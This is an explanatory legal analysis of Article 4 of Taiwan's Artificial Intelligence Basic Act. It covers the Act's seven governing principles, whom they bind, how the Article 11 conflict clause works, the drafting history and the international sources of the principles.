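# The seven governing principles of Taiwan's AI Basic Act

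## What is Taiwan's AI Basic Act, and whom do its seven principles bind?

Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Basic Act (人工智慧基本法) is a statute of 20 articles that sets the aims and principles of government policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, passed it on 23 December 2025. It took effect on 14 January 2026, the day the president promulgated it. Article 4 lists seven principles that the government must follow when it promotes AI research and use. English versions are translations of the authoritative Chinese text, which the Presidential Office published as *人工智慧基本法* (2026).

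Article 1 lists the Act's purposes. Some concern growth: a "smart nation", human-centred AI research, an AI industry and international competitiveness. Others concern protection, including a safe environment for using AI, digital equality, people's basic rights and social ethics. Under the same article, other laws apply where the Act has no provision on a point.

Article 3 defines AI as a system that can operate autonomously and that uses machine learning and algorithms to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions from input or sensing. The outputs serve explicit or implicit goals and affect a physical or virtual environment. Chou's introduction to the Act for hospital researchers, *「人工智慧基本法」簡介* (周, 2026), says the definition draws on the US National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The definition is broad enough to cover both a chatbot and a driverless bus. The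 Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese legal-reform group, complained in 2024 that an early draft defined AI using terms it left undefined, such as "machine learning", and the final text still does this.

Article 2 puts the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) in charge of the Act at the national level. Matters within an industry stay with its sector regulator (目的事業主管機關), such as the Financial Supervisory Commission for banks or the Ministry of Health and Welfare for hospitals. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) writes the risk framework that sector regulators follow when they make their own AI rules. Article 6 adds a committee under the premier that coordinates national AI policy and must meet at least once a year.

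### What a basic act is

A basic act sets the government's aims, principles and duties in one field and leaves the detailed rules to other laws. Taiwanese lawyers contrast it with an implementing statute (作用法), which carries out the policy. Chang Chung-hsin (章, 2026) draws this distinction in *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*, an article on the Act and intellectual property, and classes the AI Basic Act as soft law. Chang's example of the opposite approach is the European Union's AI Act, which places safety duties on companies according to the risk of their systems, bans some uses and sets heavy fines for violations.

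Japan also has many basic acts. They have the same formal force as any other statute but seldom contain provisions that directly affect citizens' rights and duties, according to a legal dictionary quoted in *「基本法」とは*, a slide from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT).

Some of Taiwan's basic acts grant rights, although such acts usually do not. The Judicial Reform Foundation pointed out that the basic act on education lets people request academic evaluation and obliges the government to offer relief when someone infringes the rights of teachers or students. The basic act on indigenous peoples recognises rights to land and natural resources. Legislators could therefore have written rights into the AI Basic Act. The Foundation also wanted the Act to name an authority and set a deadline for reviewing other laws. The legislature did both, but included no list of rights. Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic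 Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025) reports that opposition parties, which held the majority, named the NSTC as the authority over the objections of the ruling party, whose legislators argued that basic laws traditionally name none.

### The duty falls on the government

The seven principles, in the order of Article 4 and with English names that follow the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* page, are:

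1. sustainable development and well-being (永續發展與福祉)
2. human autonomy (人類自主)
3. privacy protection and data governance (隱私保護與資料治理)
4. cybersecurity and safety (資安與安全)
5. transparency and explainability (透明與可解釋)
6. fairness and non-discrimination (公平與不歧視)
7. accountability (問責)

The seven principles bind the government, because the text introducing them has 政府 ("the government") as its subject and 應 ("shall") as its verb. When the government promotes AI research and use, it shall develop good governance and infrastructure and follow the principles. It shall do so on the premise of attending to the public interest, digital equality, innovative research and development, and national competitiveness.

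The Chinese verb for "attending to", 兼顧, means keeping several concerns in view at once and does not rank them. A ministry that chose a weak labelling rule because a strict one would burden local developers could cite the opening words of Article 4 in its defence, while critics could cite the fifth principle against it. The article requires the ministry to consider both but lets it decide how to weigh them.

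The Act does not define "government" either. In discussing Article 11, Chang takes the word to mean the cabinet and the agencies below it, which leaves out the legislature and the courts. Article 2 makes city and county governments the responsible authorities at the local level.

The opening words govern all seven principles, including those that seem to bind everyone when read alone. The fourth calls for security measures during AI research and use without specifying who should take them, and the seventh calls for "corresponding responsibility" without specifying whose. Lee and Li's *Draft of AI Basic Act Released*, a law firm summary of the cabinet's own bill of August 2025, described accountability as something developers and users of AI owe. Chang, however, concludes that the Act does not extend to private companies or individuals, and the lawyers Li and Hsiung, in *AI Watch*, agree that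 it imposes no obligations on the private sector.

A company whose hiring software discriminates therefore does not violate Article 4, though it may well violate another law. Li and Hsiung give the example of a person injured by a self-driving car, who could try to hold the manufacturer liable under Article 7 of the Consumer Protection Act, or the user under Article 184 of the Civil Code. The Personal Data Protection Act and the Medical Devices Act apply to AI as they do to other technology. Sector regulators can also impose new duties on companies later, through the rules they write under Article 16.

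One sentence in the Act comes close to imposing a duty on private parties. Article 5 requires an AI product or system to carry clear cautions or warnings, but only after a sector regulator, in consultation with MODA, has found it to be a high-risk application. A high-risk application is a use that could seriously harm an interest such as life, property or basic rights. In practice, the manufacturer would presumably have to print the warning, but the Act sets no penalty for omitting it.

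None of the Act's 20 articles contains a fine or any other penalty, and none gives a person a right to sue, whether against a company or an agency that ignores a principle. Article 16 requires harmful uses to be restricted or prohibited "in accordance with laws and regulations" (依法令), so the power to do so must come from other laws or regulations. Article 17 requires the government to settle who is liable for high-risk applications and to set up remedies, compensation or insurance, but the government has not yet created such a scheme, so victims cannot claim under it.

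### Where the principles can decide a conflict

Article 11 gives the principles a more definite legal function. Under its first paragraph, when the interpretation or application of the rules for AI research and use conflicts with other rules, promoting the provision of new technology and services has priority, but only "on the premise of conforming to the basic principles of Article 4" (in translation), which are the seven principles.

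Suppose the financial regulator allows banks to decide small loans by automated scoring and to notify applicants with a standard message, but an older rule requires banks to explain every refusal. A bank's system then turns down a shop owner with the words "score insufficient". Article 11 favours reading the older rule so that this message counts as an explanation, since the bank can then run the new service without staff to write letters. But the fifth principle calls for appropriate disclosure that helps people understand how an AI output affects their rights and interests. The message hardly does that, so the shop owner could argue that the lenient reading fails the condition and loses its priority. The bank would have a much stronger case if the message had set out the main reasons for the score.

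Chang also considers a more realistic case. Taiwan's National Central Library must keep master's and doctoral theses and let visitors read them, even where the author objects to publication. Chang asks whether the library could invoke Article 11 to copy those theses into a language model's training data without permission, because doing so would promote a new technology. Chang prefers to believe that it could not, since the copying would not conform to Article 4. On this reading, the proviso could block a lot, but the link to Article 4 is loose, because that article does not mention copyright and Chang has to derive copyright protection from principles such as human autonomy and transparency.

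Chang also doubts that Article 11 can override much. Taiwan's general statute on legislation, the Central Regulation Standard Act (中央法規標準法), provides that a special law prevails over a general one, and it makes no exception for basic acts. On this view, copyright law would still apply as the special law, despite Article 11. Chang also finds it unclear which rules count as "relevant regulations" and which as "other regulations". Article 11 might still prevail, because the same legislature passed both statutes and Article 11 is a later provision written for such conflicts, but its wording is too loose to make this argument secure. The clause seems safer to use for choosing between two plausible readings than for setting aside a clear rule in another statute.

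### The human rights objection

Critics attacked an earlier version of this clause as soon as the NSTC published its draft in July 2024. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights' *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air* argued that the draft had no concrete means of governance, because it listed seven principles without guidelines for carrying them out and set no procedures for agencies that develop or use AI. It also objected to Article 5 of the draft, which required that the interpretation of other laws not hinder new technology. This could place the AI Basic Act above data protection, financial supervision and medical device law, which the Association feared would remove the legal tools that already keep AI data and applications safe.

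The Association quoted the clause without its condition. Chang Chung-hsin (章, 2024), in *人工智慧基本法草案中之著作權議題探討*, reproduces Article 5 of the draft in full, and it already required conformity with the principles, then in Article 3. The cabinet's bill of August 2025 had no such clause. According to Chang's 2026 article, legislators restored it, and the priority wording comes from a proposal by Ko Ju-chun and other legislators. All three versions of the clause contain the condition, but they differ as follows (wording paraphrased):

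| Version | When the clause applies | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| NSTC draft, Article 5 | Whenever anyone interprets or applies the relevant rules | Not hindering new technology and services |
| Ko's proposal, Article 13 | When the relevant rules clash with other rules | Priority for safeguarding new technology and services, with amendment of other laws if necessary |
| AI Basic Act, Article 11 | When the relevant rules clash with other rules | Priority for promoting new technology and services |

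The enacted clause is narrower than the draft in that it applies only when there is a conflict, but it then goes further. An official who must not hinder a new service can still give equal weight to a patient's privacy, whereas one who must prioritize promoting the service starts out favoring it. The Association's worry has therefore grown stronger since 2024, and only the proviso limits the problem. The two complaints overlap here because the proviso consists of broad principles, which make it a weak safeguard.

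The complaint about governance is weaker now because the Act names an authority, sets a two-year deadline for bringing other laws into line, and requires agencies to assess the risks of the AI they use themselves. The Act still has no enforceable rights or list of banned uses. The Judicial Reform Foundation was still asking for both while the parties negotiated the final text, in *Is Anyone There?*, which dismissed the Act's principles as "seven vague principles".

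There is a serious case for starting with principles. Wang (王), in *人工智慧倫理規範的立法*, a study of the draft's ethical principles, argues that they can set the basic values of a society that uses AI and so guide later laws. Without that guidance, a health regulator and a transport regulator might each write rules based on a different idea of fairness or human oversight. Detailed law also carries risks. Kuo (郭), in *人工智慧全面監管時代來臨？*, an analysis of the EU's AI Act, warns of mismatched regulation and of the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody knows enough about a new technology to regulate it well, but by the time its effects are clear, it is hard to change. Sector regulators can revise an ordinance faster than a parliament can revise a code. In the meantime, existing laws on liability, personal data and medical devices remain in force.

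Even Access Now, an international digital rights group that wants binding limits on AI, supported putting the seven principles into law. In its *Submission of initial inputs on preview of the draft* (2024), it asked the NSTC how the principles would apply to private actors, and how people could complain about the misuse of personal data and obtain a remedy. The case for a principles-first law depends on how later rules settle these questions. The Judicial Reform Foundation compared the 2024 draft to paying everyone to drive before writing the traffic rules, and the enacted Act still puts funding first. Articles 9 and 10 already direct the government to fund and subsidise AI, while it has until January 2028 to bring its other laws into line.

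## What does each principle require?

Each of the seven clauses in Article 4 repeats the "shall" (應) of the opening words, so how much a clause demands depends mostly on the next verb. A duty to "ensure" something demands more than a duty to "promote" it. The headings are a less reliable guide because some name an idea that the clause leaves out. Wang compared the NSTC's draft with one by a private foundation and found the ethical principles in both close to those of other countries, but disagreed with how the drafts turned those principles into legal provisions.

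The table lists the main verbs of each clause and the other articles that add detail. The verbs are translated from the Chinese text published by Taiwan's Presidential Office.

| Principle | Main verbs | Other articles |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable development and well-being | attend to (兼顧), provide (提供), reduce (降低) | 5, 7, 15 |
| Human autonomy | support (支持), respect (尊重), allow (允許) | 13, on cultural values only |
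| Privacy protection and data governance | protect (保護), respect (尊重), avoid (避免), adopt (採用), promote (促進) | 13, 14 |
| Cybersecurity and safety | establish (建立), guard against (防範), ensure (確保) | 5, 16 |
| Transparency and explainability | disclose or label (揭露或標記) | 5 |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | avoid as far as possible (盡可能避免), should not cause (不應造成) | 5 |
| Accountability | ensure (確保) | 10, 17, 19 |

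### Sustainable development and well-being

The government must attend to both social fairness and environmental sustainability. It must also provide suitable education and training and reduce the digital divide, so that people can adapt to the changes AI brings. The verb for "attend to", 兼顧, also appears in the article's opening words, and in neither place does it mean that one goal takes priority over another. If a data centre would bring jobs to a poor county but strain its water supply, a ministry that weighed both effects and approved the project would have complied.

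The Act contains few specific requirements to support the environmental part of this principle. It does not limit the electricity or water that AI systems use, or require anyone to report that use. Article 5 requires the government to avoid AI applications that damage the environment, but only where they break other regulations. The explanatory notes to the cabinet's bill, which Chang quotes, set a broader goal, that AI should balance social fairness with environmental and economic development for the good of people and the planet. Such notes can help an official interpret a clause, but they are not law. Chang relies on them to include intellectual property in this principle. The words "social fairness" give that reading some support, though the enacted clause does not mention the economy.

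Other articles of the Act give firmer support to education and work. Article 7 requires the government to keep promoting education in AI and its ethics in schools, industry, public agencies and society at large. The Ministry of Education plans guidelines on how pupils up to senior high school use AI, according to *The Enactment of Taiwan AI Basic Act*, a report by the Taiwanese scholars Yu, Hsieh and Liu (2026).

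Under Article 15, the government must close the skills gaps that AI creates and help people who lose their jobs because of AI find work suited to their abilities. It must also use AI to secure workers' rights. Labour inspectors could presumably use it to search payroll records for unpaid overtime.

The duty to displaced workers is fairly concrete, but it covers help finding a job (輔導就業), not income support. The duty also depends on why the person lost the job. A call-centre worker whose employer replaces them with a chatbot clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the same worker would qualify if the employer went bankrupt because a rival had switched to chatbots. The Act does not specify who decides whether a worker qualifies, or on what evidence.

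### Human autonomy

This clause requires the government to support human autonomy, to respect cultural values and basic rights, including personality rights, and to allow human oversight. Through these steps, the government must put a human-centred approach into practice and respect the rule of law and democratic values.

Personality rights protect what belongs to someone as a person. The cabinet's notes list name, likeness and voice, so the government's concern would cover a cloned voice in an advertisement. Chang adds an author's right to be named as the author. The clause does not define "cultural values", but Article 13 requires the government to work towards training data good enough for AI systems to reflect Taiwan's cultural diversity. For example, a ministry might pay for more material in indigenous languages.

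The Act uses a weak verb for human oversight, "allow" (允許). A person must be able to supervise the system, but no one is required to do so or to approve a decision before it takes effect. Suppose a welfare office lets software stop people's benefits and gives its staff a button to reverse the decision, but no time to check the cases. The office has arguably allowed oversight. A critic could reply that a human-centred approach has to be put "into practice", which an unused button hardly achieves. The critic's reading fits the purpose of the principle better, but the office's reading fits the wording better, and no other article mentions human oversight.

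The NSTC's minister, Wu Cheng-wen, said on 16 September 2026 that Taiwan must "ensure" human autonomy whether it develops AI or applies it, the newspaper 台灣大紀元 reported in *降低AI風險 國科會：著重人類自主* (2026). American technology leaders were then debating whether AI threatens human survival. Wu's wording is stronger than the clause's, which only requires the government to support autonomy, and a minister's remark cannot change that requirement.

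The next day the cabinet had to respond to calls from the heads of the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI to slow the development of the most advanced models. Its spokesperson listed all seven principles but presented AI as a continuing global trend in which Taiwan would keep its key position. According to *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢* (謝, 2026), the NSTC's deputy minister said the government would take two years to build mechanisms for risk management and data governance. In that account, neither official proposed a specific rule on human oversight.

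### Privacy protection and data governance

The third clause requires the government to protect personal data, respect companies' trade secrets, avoid the risk of leaks and adopt data minimisation. The government must also promote the opening and reuse of non-sensitive data, provided this respects the constitutional right to privacy.

Data minimisation means collecting and using no more personal data than a purpose needs. For example, a hospital using software to predict how many beds it will need next week can use admission dates and wards without patients' names. The Act does not define the term, but Article 14 sets out some of what it requires. Sector regulators, in consultation with the data protection authority, must avoid unnecessary collection, processing and use of personal data in AI work. They must also promote data protection by design and by default, which means building privacy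 into a system from the start and making the most private setting the standard one. Because the Act requires only that regulators "consult" (會商) the data protection authority, the authority can give its views but cannot veto their decisions.

Article 13 is in tension with data minimisation because it calls for more data. The government must establish mechanisms for opening, sharing and reusing data so that AI developers can use more of it, and must strive to improve its quality and quantity.

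In theory, the two aims concern different data. In the notes Chang quotes, the cabinet explains "non-sensitive" as neither personal nor confidential, so opening bus timetables or rainfall records does not affect anyone's privacy. But the clause itself does not include that explanation, and data protection lawyers often use "sensitive data" for a narrower class, such as health or criminal records. An official who read the word in that sense could treat a person's shopping history as non-sensitive and open it. The condition about constitutional privacy should prevent this, though it would be safer if the clause used "non-personal" instead.

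Records that were once personal raise a harder problem. Suppose a health agency removes names from hospital files and shares the files with developers. If a file still shows a rare disease, a birth date and a small township, a neighbour may still be able to work out whose it is. Removing those details protects the patient but also removes what a researcher studying the disease needs most. Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 contains a test for deciding how much detail the agency should remove.

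The clause puts privacy first, because the government may promote the opening of data only within the constitutional limit. Article 13 does not repeat that limit, and policy before the Act leaned towards supplying data. Yu and colleagues count eight guidelines on training data that MODA issued between 2023 and 2025, and report that access to high-quality data was the top priority. A regulator who follows the Act closely should therefore read Article 13 together with the third principle.

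Trade secrets and copyright raise a similar question about other people's data. Chang argues that the government may open only data that agencies produce with public money, since forcing private owners to share would take their work for the benefit of a few AI companies. MODA's draft law on data reuse, which the cabinet was still discussing when Chang's article came out in February 2026, defined government data to include whatever agencies "obtain" in the course of their duties. That could cover a photographer's pictures in a ministry's files. The Act mentions intellectual property only in Article 13, which directs the government to safeguard it. Legislators considered making its protection a separate principle but left it out of the final list.

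### Cybersecurity and safety

Chinese uses the word 安全 for both security and safety, which makes this clause harder to interpret than it looks. Security concerns attacks on a system, such as someone putting a sticker on a road sign so that a driverless bus misreads it. Safety in operation concerns harm that a system causes with no attacker involved, as could happen if the bus failed to recognise a pedestrian in heavy rain.

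The clause requires the government to ensure that protective cybersecurity measures (資安防護措施) are in place during AI research and use to guard against threats and attacks. The government must also ensure that systems are robust and safe. A robust system keeps working in unusual conditions such as heavy rain, so this requirement could cover the bus that fails to detect the pedestrian.

Whether they do depends on how the parts of the sentence fit together. MODA's English press release, *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*, treats robustness as the result of cybersecurity measures. On that reading, the bus company needs little more than good defences against hackers. Yu and colleagues interpret the principle more broadly, to include both resistance to misuse and security by design. They suggest that regulators could turn the principles into tests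 of robustness, including whether a system still works when real conditions differ from its training data.

The broader reading is more convincing because the heading lists 資安 (cybersecurity) and 安全 separately, and 安全 would add nothing if it meant only protection from attack. But the clause names no measure for operational safety, such as testing before use or reporting accidents. It also barely addresses systems that work as their makers intended and still do harm, such as a companion app that keeps a teenager awake all night. Article 5 fits that case better because it makes the best interests of children and adolescents a guiding principle for the government.

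MODA's Risk Classification Framework fills part of the gap. It divides risks into three groups: flaws in a system's technical design, problems in operation and human interaction after deployment, and effects on society and the environment, as Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社) reported in *數發部公告AI風險分類框架 助各部會識別評估與應對* (2026). The groups contain 20 subcategories. A bus that cannot see in the rain would count as a design flaw, whether or not anyone attacked it. Sector regulators have to follow the framework, so it supports operational safety more firmly than the fourth principle does.

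### Transparency and explainability

This principle requires appropriate disclosure or labelling of AI outputs, to help people assess possible risks and understand the effect on their rights and interests, and so make AI more trustworthy. Of the seven clauses, this one differs most from its heading, which includes explainability (可解釋) although the clause does not contain the word "explain".

Labels, disclosures and explanations give people different amounts of information about an AI-assisted decision. Suppose a university uses software to rank scholarship applicants and rejects a student. A label might read "AI helped to produce this ranking." A disclosure might add that the software considered grades and family income. With an explanation, the student would learn that the application failed mainly because of two low grades in the final year. Only the explanation would help the student see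 what to challenge or improve. Because the clause refers to disclosure "or" labelling, an agency could argue that the label is enough.

The clause's stated purpose weakens that argument, as it did the bank's case for its "score insufficient" message. The cabinet's explanatory notes go further and call for efforts to make the decision process itself understandable to users and affected people, while balancing this against accuracy. Anyone who wants to read a right to reasons into the clause will rely on those notes, but the legislative history is less helpful to them. Chang records that the opposition Taiwan People's Party proposed an express duty to strengthen explainability and traceability, which the legislature did not adopt. The safest conclusion is that the clause permits a sector regulator to require explanations but does not itself require them.

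The government has started with labelling. The Ministry of Digital Affairs summarises this part of the Act in English as disclosure or labelling of "AI-generated content", which seems to mean pictures and text more than decisions about people. Yu and colleagues report that in March 2026 the ministry drafted guidelines on labelling such content and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). They also report that the Ministry of Labor has committed to issuing guidelines that would require employers to inform workers when they introduce or use AI. This would go beyond labelling outputs by telling workers that a system exists, but a worker whom the system rated poorly would still need to ask why.

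Chang would extend the principle to training data, so that authors could find out whether a developer had copied their work. But the clause covers only an AI system's output, so a duty to list its training data would need a separate rule.

### Fairness and non-discrimination

The sixth clause contains a duty of effort and a duty about results. During AI research and use, the government must ensure that the risk of algorithmic bias and discrimination is avoided "as far as possible" (盡可能). The duty about results, that AI should not produce discriminatory results for particular groups, does not have that qualification.

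The difference matters when someone has been careful and the outcome is still bad. For example, a public agency's recruitment software might invite 60 of 100 men to interview but only 30 of 100 equally qualified women, even though the agency had checked the training data, tested the software and corrected every fault it found. The agency has a good case that it did all it could to avoid bias, but it has still produced a discriminatory result, and its efforts do not excuse that. The grammar supports this reading, because the clause on discrimination has its own "should not" (不應) in the Chinese, so "as far as possible" does not carry over to it.

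The clause uses 不應 ("should not"), which is milder than 不得 ("must not"), the term Taiwanese statutes normally use to forbid something. 不得 appears nowhere in the Act. The clause also does not list the groups it protects or define when an unequal result becomes discrimination. If the men in the example had, on average, more of the experience the job needs, the agency could defend some of the difference, but the Act has no test for how much. Someone the software treats unfairly for reasons unrelated to any group would have to rely on the weaker duty to avoid bias.

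Other laws give more definite protection. Article 5 of the Act requires the government to avoid AI applications that involve bias or discrimination in breach of existing rules. MODA listed job matching and managing workers among the areas where AI affects basic rights in *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告*, a human rights assessment that the legislature requested when it passed the Act. The ministry considers that the Employment Service Act, which bans discrimination in hiring, still applies within its scope when a decision involves AI. For a rejected applicant, that statute is a better starting point than the sixth principle.

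### Accountability

The last and shortest clause requires the government to ensure that "corresponding responsibility" is borne, including responsibility for internal governance and external social responsibility. "Ensure" is a strong verb, but the clause does not specify who must bear the responsibility, for which acts, or to whom they must answer.

Internal governance is the easier half of the clause to specify. Article 19 requires government bodies that use AI to adopt rules for its use or a system of internal controls, suited to the work they do. The NSTC already set similar requirements through research grants before the Act. According to Yu and colleagues, it and the AI Center of Excellence, a Taiwanese research body, require grant recipients to assess the trustworthiness of their own AI and disclose their datasets. Researchers who ignore these conditions break the terms of their grants,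 so the conditions provide more concrete accountability than anything in the clause.

"External social responsibility" is vaguer. Companies often use the phrase for voluntary good works. The Act's closest thing to a concrete duty is in Article 10, which requires the government to report every year on the results of its AI funding and publish its findings. This makes ministries accountable for their AI spending, but it does not help people harmed by AI systems.

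The cabinet's notes come closer to dividing responsibility. They name developers, deployers and end users, and call for each to bear a suitable share throughout a system's life. Yu and colleagues similarly read the principle as a guarantee that responsibility cannot become diffused among developers, integrators and users when harm occurs, which is a sensible aim. But suppose a hospital's triage software underrates a patient's chest pain. The developer trained it on too few women, the hospital set the alarm threshold too high, and a nurse accepted the score without looking at the patient. "Corresponding responsibility" suggests that each should bear part of the blame, but the clause gives no method for dividing it. For high-risk applications, Article 17 leaves that task to a liability scheme that the government has yet to create.

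## Where did the seven principles come from?

Much of Article 4's wording dates from the draft that the NSTC published in July 2024, but the ideas are older. International bodies had published similar lists by the spring of 2019, and Taiwan's science ministry wrote its own later that year.

### From the first bill to the statute

Legislators acted before the ministries did. According to Chang Chung-hsin, a group of 21 led by Hsu Yu-jen (許毓仁) introduced the first AI bill in May 2019. The two international lists closest to Article 4 appeared that spring. An expert group set up by the European Commission published the EU Ethics Guidelines in April. On 22 May, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted five AI principles in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). OECD recommendations do not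 legally bind its members, and Taiwan is not a member, so Taiwan's drafters could copy, change or ignore the list.

In September 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology, the NSTC's predecessor, issued guidelines for AI researchers (人工智慧科研發展指引). They set out three core values, namely human-centredness, sustainable development, and diversity and inclusion. Eight guidelines followed:

- common good and well-being
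- fairness and non-discrimination
- autonomy and control
- safety
- personal privacy and data governance
- transparency and traceability
- explainability
- accountability and communication

The ministry's earlier list becomes very close to the Act's seven principles if transparency and explainability are merged. However, the Act's headings omit the words "control" and "traceability", and Article 4 binds the government, whereas the ministry wrote for scientists.

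The NSTC opened its draft for comment from 15 July to 13 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Science and Technology Council opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*. It sent the draft to the cabinet on 22 October. In February 2025 the cabinet handed the bill to MODA because the bill touched on national security and high-risk AI, and MODA already dealt with risk management and data governance. Chang adds that MODA was also supposed to interpret the provisions afterwards. The cabinet sent its bill to the legislature on 28 August 2025. MODA took the bill through the legislature, but when legislators passed the Act on 23 December, they chose the NSTC to administer it.

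### What changed after July 2024

The draft's clauses on transparency and accountability, quoted in Chang's 2024 article, match the enacted text word for word. A July 2024 BlockTempo news summary of the draft already contains the main elements of the other five clauses, including human oversight, data minimisation and the reuse of non-sensitive data. A summary cannot show whether individual words changed, but it rules out a wholesale rewrite.

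The headings changed and then changed back. An NSTC official's trip report, *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程* (王, 2025), lists the principles in the cabinet's bill as sustainability, human autonomy, privacy protection and data governance, safety, transparency and explainability, fairness, and accountability. That list omits "well-being", "cybersecurity" and "non-discrimination", all of which are in the Act. The return of "cybersecurity" matters most, because the argument that the fourth principle covers accidents as well as attacks depends on the heading having separate words for security and safety.

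The cabinet's explanatory notes accompany a bill whose headings differ from the Act's. They are still the best official guide to what the drafters meant, but some notes may not exactly fit the enacted clauses.

More important changes happened outside the list. Article 12 of the NSTC's draft exempted AI research from the liability rules until someone put the AI to use, but still required the research to follow the seven principles. This was arguably the only place where the draft applied the principles directly to developers. The Judicial Reform Foundation objected to the exemption because the draft did not define "research", "development" or "application", so a company could escape responsibility by describing its product as still in testing.

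Article 17 of the Act keeps the exemption but narrows it to exclude real-world tests and products and services that use research results. K&L Gates' *Taiwan's Executive Yuan Has Passed the Draft Bill of the Basic Act* (2025) reports that the cabinet's bill already contained these limits. The Act also omits the requirement that exempt research follow the principles.

Under the 2024 draft, a start-up testing a delivery robot on a public pavement could have argued that it was still doing research, which would have exempted it from the liability rules but not from the principles. Under the Act, the exemption does not cover such a test, so the liability scheme would apply if the robot counted as high-risk, once the government has created that scheme. While the robot stays in the laboratory, neither the scheme nor the principles bind the start-up. This arrangement protects the public better, since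 a robot in a laboratory can hurt few people, but it removed the only rule that bound developers directly to the principles.

The same draft article would have required the government to build trust in AI through "standards, verification, testing, labelling, disclosure, traceability or accountability" (in translation). It also called for rules on responsibility for AI applications in general. The Act requires such rules only for high-risk applications and does not contain the word for traceability (溯源). Traceability means being able to reconstruct which data and steps led to an output. Without a record of them, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a wrong diagnosis came from poor training data or from a setting that the hospital changed.

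The list also nearly included an eighth principle, on intellectual property. Wan Mei-ling and 17 other legislators proposed it, citing a 2023 letter in which Taiwan's intellectual property office said that training a model on copyrighted works involves copying them and needs permission. Ko Ju-chun's group accepted the idea in an amendment, but the final text left it out. Chang suspects that legislators feared the principle would slow AI development.

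### The sources the drafters named

Chou, of National Taiwan University Hospital's ethics centre, names an international source for five of the seven principles. The table shows these alongside the EU's list and the OECD's list, with the OECD's current headings.

| AI Basic Act | Source named by Chou | OECD AI Principles | EU Ethics Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable development and well-being | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Societal and environmental well-being |
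| Human autonomy | OECD Recommendation, 2019 | Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Human agency and oversight |
| Privacy protection and data governance | None | Same principle as for human autonomy | Privacy and data governance |
| Cybersecurity and safety | Singapore's generative AI framework, 2024 | Robustness, security and safety | Technical robustness and safety |
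| Transparency and explainability | EU Ethics Guidelines, 2019 | Transparency and explainability | Transparency |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | None | Same principle as for human autonomy | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Accountability | Singapore's generative AI framework, 2024 | Accountability | Accountability |

Chou probably took these attributions from the official notes. Chou's account of human autonomy, for example, repeats almost word for word the note that Chang quotes, including the list of name, likeness and voice. The extracts in Chang's article do not name a foreign source, but Chang shortened several of them.

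Article 4 resembles the EU list in number and grouping. Each of the EU's seven requirements has one counterpart in the Act, and the order is the same except that the Act moves the EU's sixth requirement to the front and swaps robustness with privacy. The OECD instead puts autonomy, privacy and fairness into a single principle. Premier Cho Jung-tai grouped them similarly in June 2024, when he told legislators, according to BlockTempo, that the bill would focus on human autonomy, "including" privacy, personality rights and non-discrimination. The draft published the following month gave privacy and fairness their own clauses.

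The wording is more mixed. "Privacy and data governance" is the EU's heading, and the science ministry had already used nearly the same phrase in 2019. "Transparency and explainability" is the OECD's heading. "Sustainable development and well-being" is also the OECD's, except that the OECD's version begins with "inclusive growth".

The notes are closer to the OECD text. The note on autonomy calls for respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values throughout an AI system's life cycle, which is close to a translation of the OECD's wording. In this case, the resemblance is consistent with Chou's naming of the OECD as the source.

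For sustainability, Chou credits the Hiroshima code, a set of voluntary commitments for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023. But the note describes results that benefit "people and the planet", and the OECD's first principle uses the same words. The most likely explanation is that both influenced the drafters, since the Hiroshima code was built on the OECD AI Principles.

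The named source also explains only part of the Act's definition of AI. Chou traces the definition to an American statute of 2020, which refers to "human-defined objectives" and "real or virtual environments". The Act refers instead to explicit or implicit goals and to a physical or virtual environment, and adds "content" to the possible outputs. The OECD made all three changes to its own definition in November 2023, eight months before the NSTC published its draft. The drafters may well have consulted the American statute, but their wording is much closer to the OECD's.

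The attribution of the transparency principle to the EU fits the principle's substance better than its heading. Like the cabinet's note, the EU Ethics Guidelines discuss the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, warning that a system that is easier to explain may be less accurate.

Singapore's framework, published in May 2024, is a plausible source for the note on accountability, since both treat responsibility as shared among the different parties behind an AI system. But it was not the origin of everything in the Act about liability, because in September 2023 a private Taiwanese draft had already proposed remedies, compensation and insurance for harm from AI.

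Chou names no source for the privacy or fairness principles, but Chou's definition of data minimisation closely follows the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, including the requirement that the data be adequate and relevant. The closest precedent for fairness is the Taiwanese science ministry's guideline of the same name.

### What the clauses left out

The drafters left some of the most useful guidance out of the clauses. Only the cabinet's note on accountability distinguishes between developers, deployers and end users, and it does not explain how to divide responsibility among them. As a rule of thumb, Singapore's framework allocates responsibility according to how much control each party has. The OECD similarly ties the duty to manage risk to each party's role, context and ability to act.

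This rule would give a court a starting point in the case of the hospital whose triage software underrated a patient's chest pain. The developer controlled the training data, and the hospital controlled the alarm threshold. The nurse could have examined the patient, but may have had 30 others waiting. A judge could still disagree about each party's share of responsibility, but would know which facts to ask about.

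The weighing of accuracy against explainability also appears only in the notes. A city might want software to decide which families get a home visit from a social worker. One model finds 90 of every 100 families in need, but nobody can say why it picked them. Another finds 84, using a short list of factors that a social worker can read out. Under the notes, the city would compare what the six extra families gain with what every family loses when it cannot learn the reasons. Under the enacted clause, the city could choose the opaque model and label it without making that comparison.

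The OECD asks for more than either the clause or the note. Under its transparency principle, people harmed by an AI output should get information that lets them challenge it. Under its safety principle, there should be ways to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD added that safeguard in May 2024, two months before the NSTC published its draft, but Article 4 has no equivalent. The "human oversight" in Article 4 could include a power to switch a system off, but a ministry would have to interpret it that way.

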